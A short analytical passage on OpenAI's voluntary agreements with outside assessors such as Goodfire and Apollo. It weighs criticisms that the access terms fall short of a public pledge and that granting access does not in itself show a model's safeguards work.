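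Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary agreements but concludes that they do not fulfil Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The criticism of the access terms is also fair by GovAI's definition, because an employee doing similar work would not normally need approval to talk to a colleague.

Access is also not evidence that a model is safe. The agreements show what OpenAI is willing to let assessors examine, but the public will not learn whether the safeguards work until the assessors report. Those reports may omit some findings. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said and Apollo cannot establish it another way, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined, but not what the employee said.
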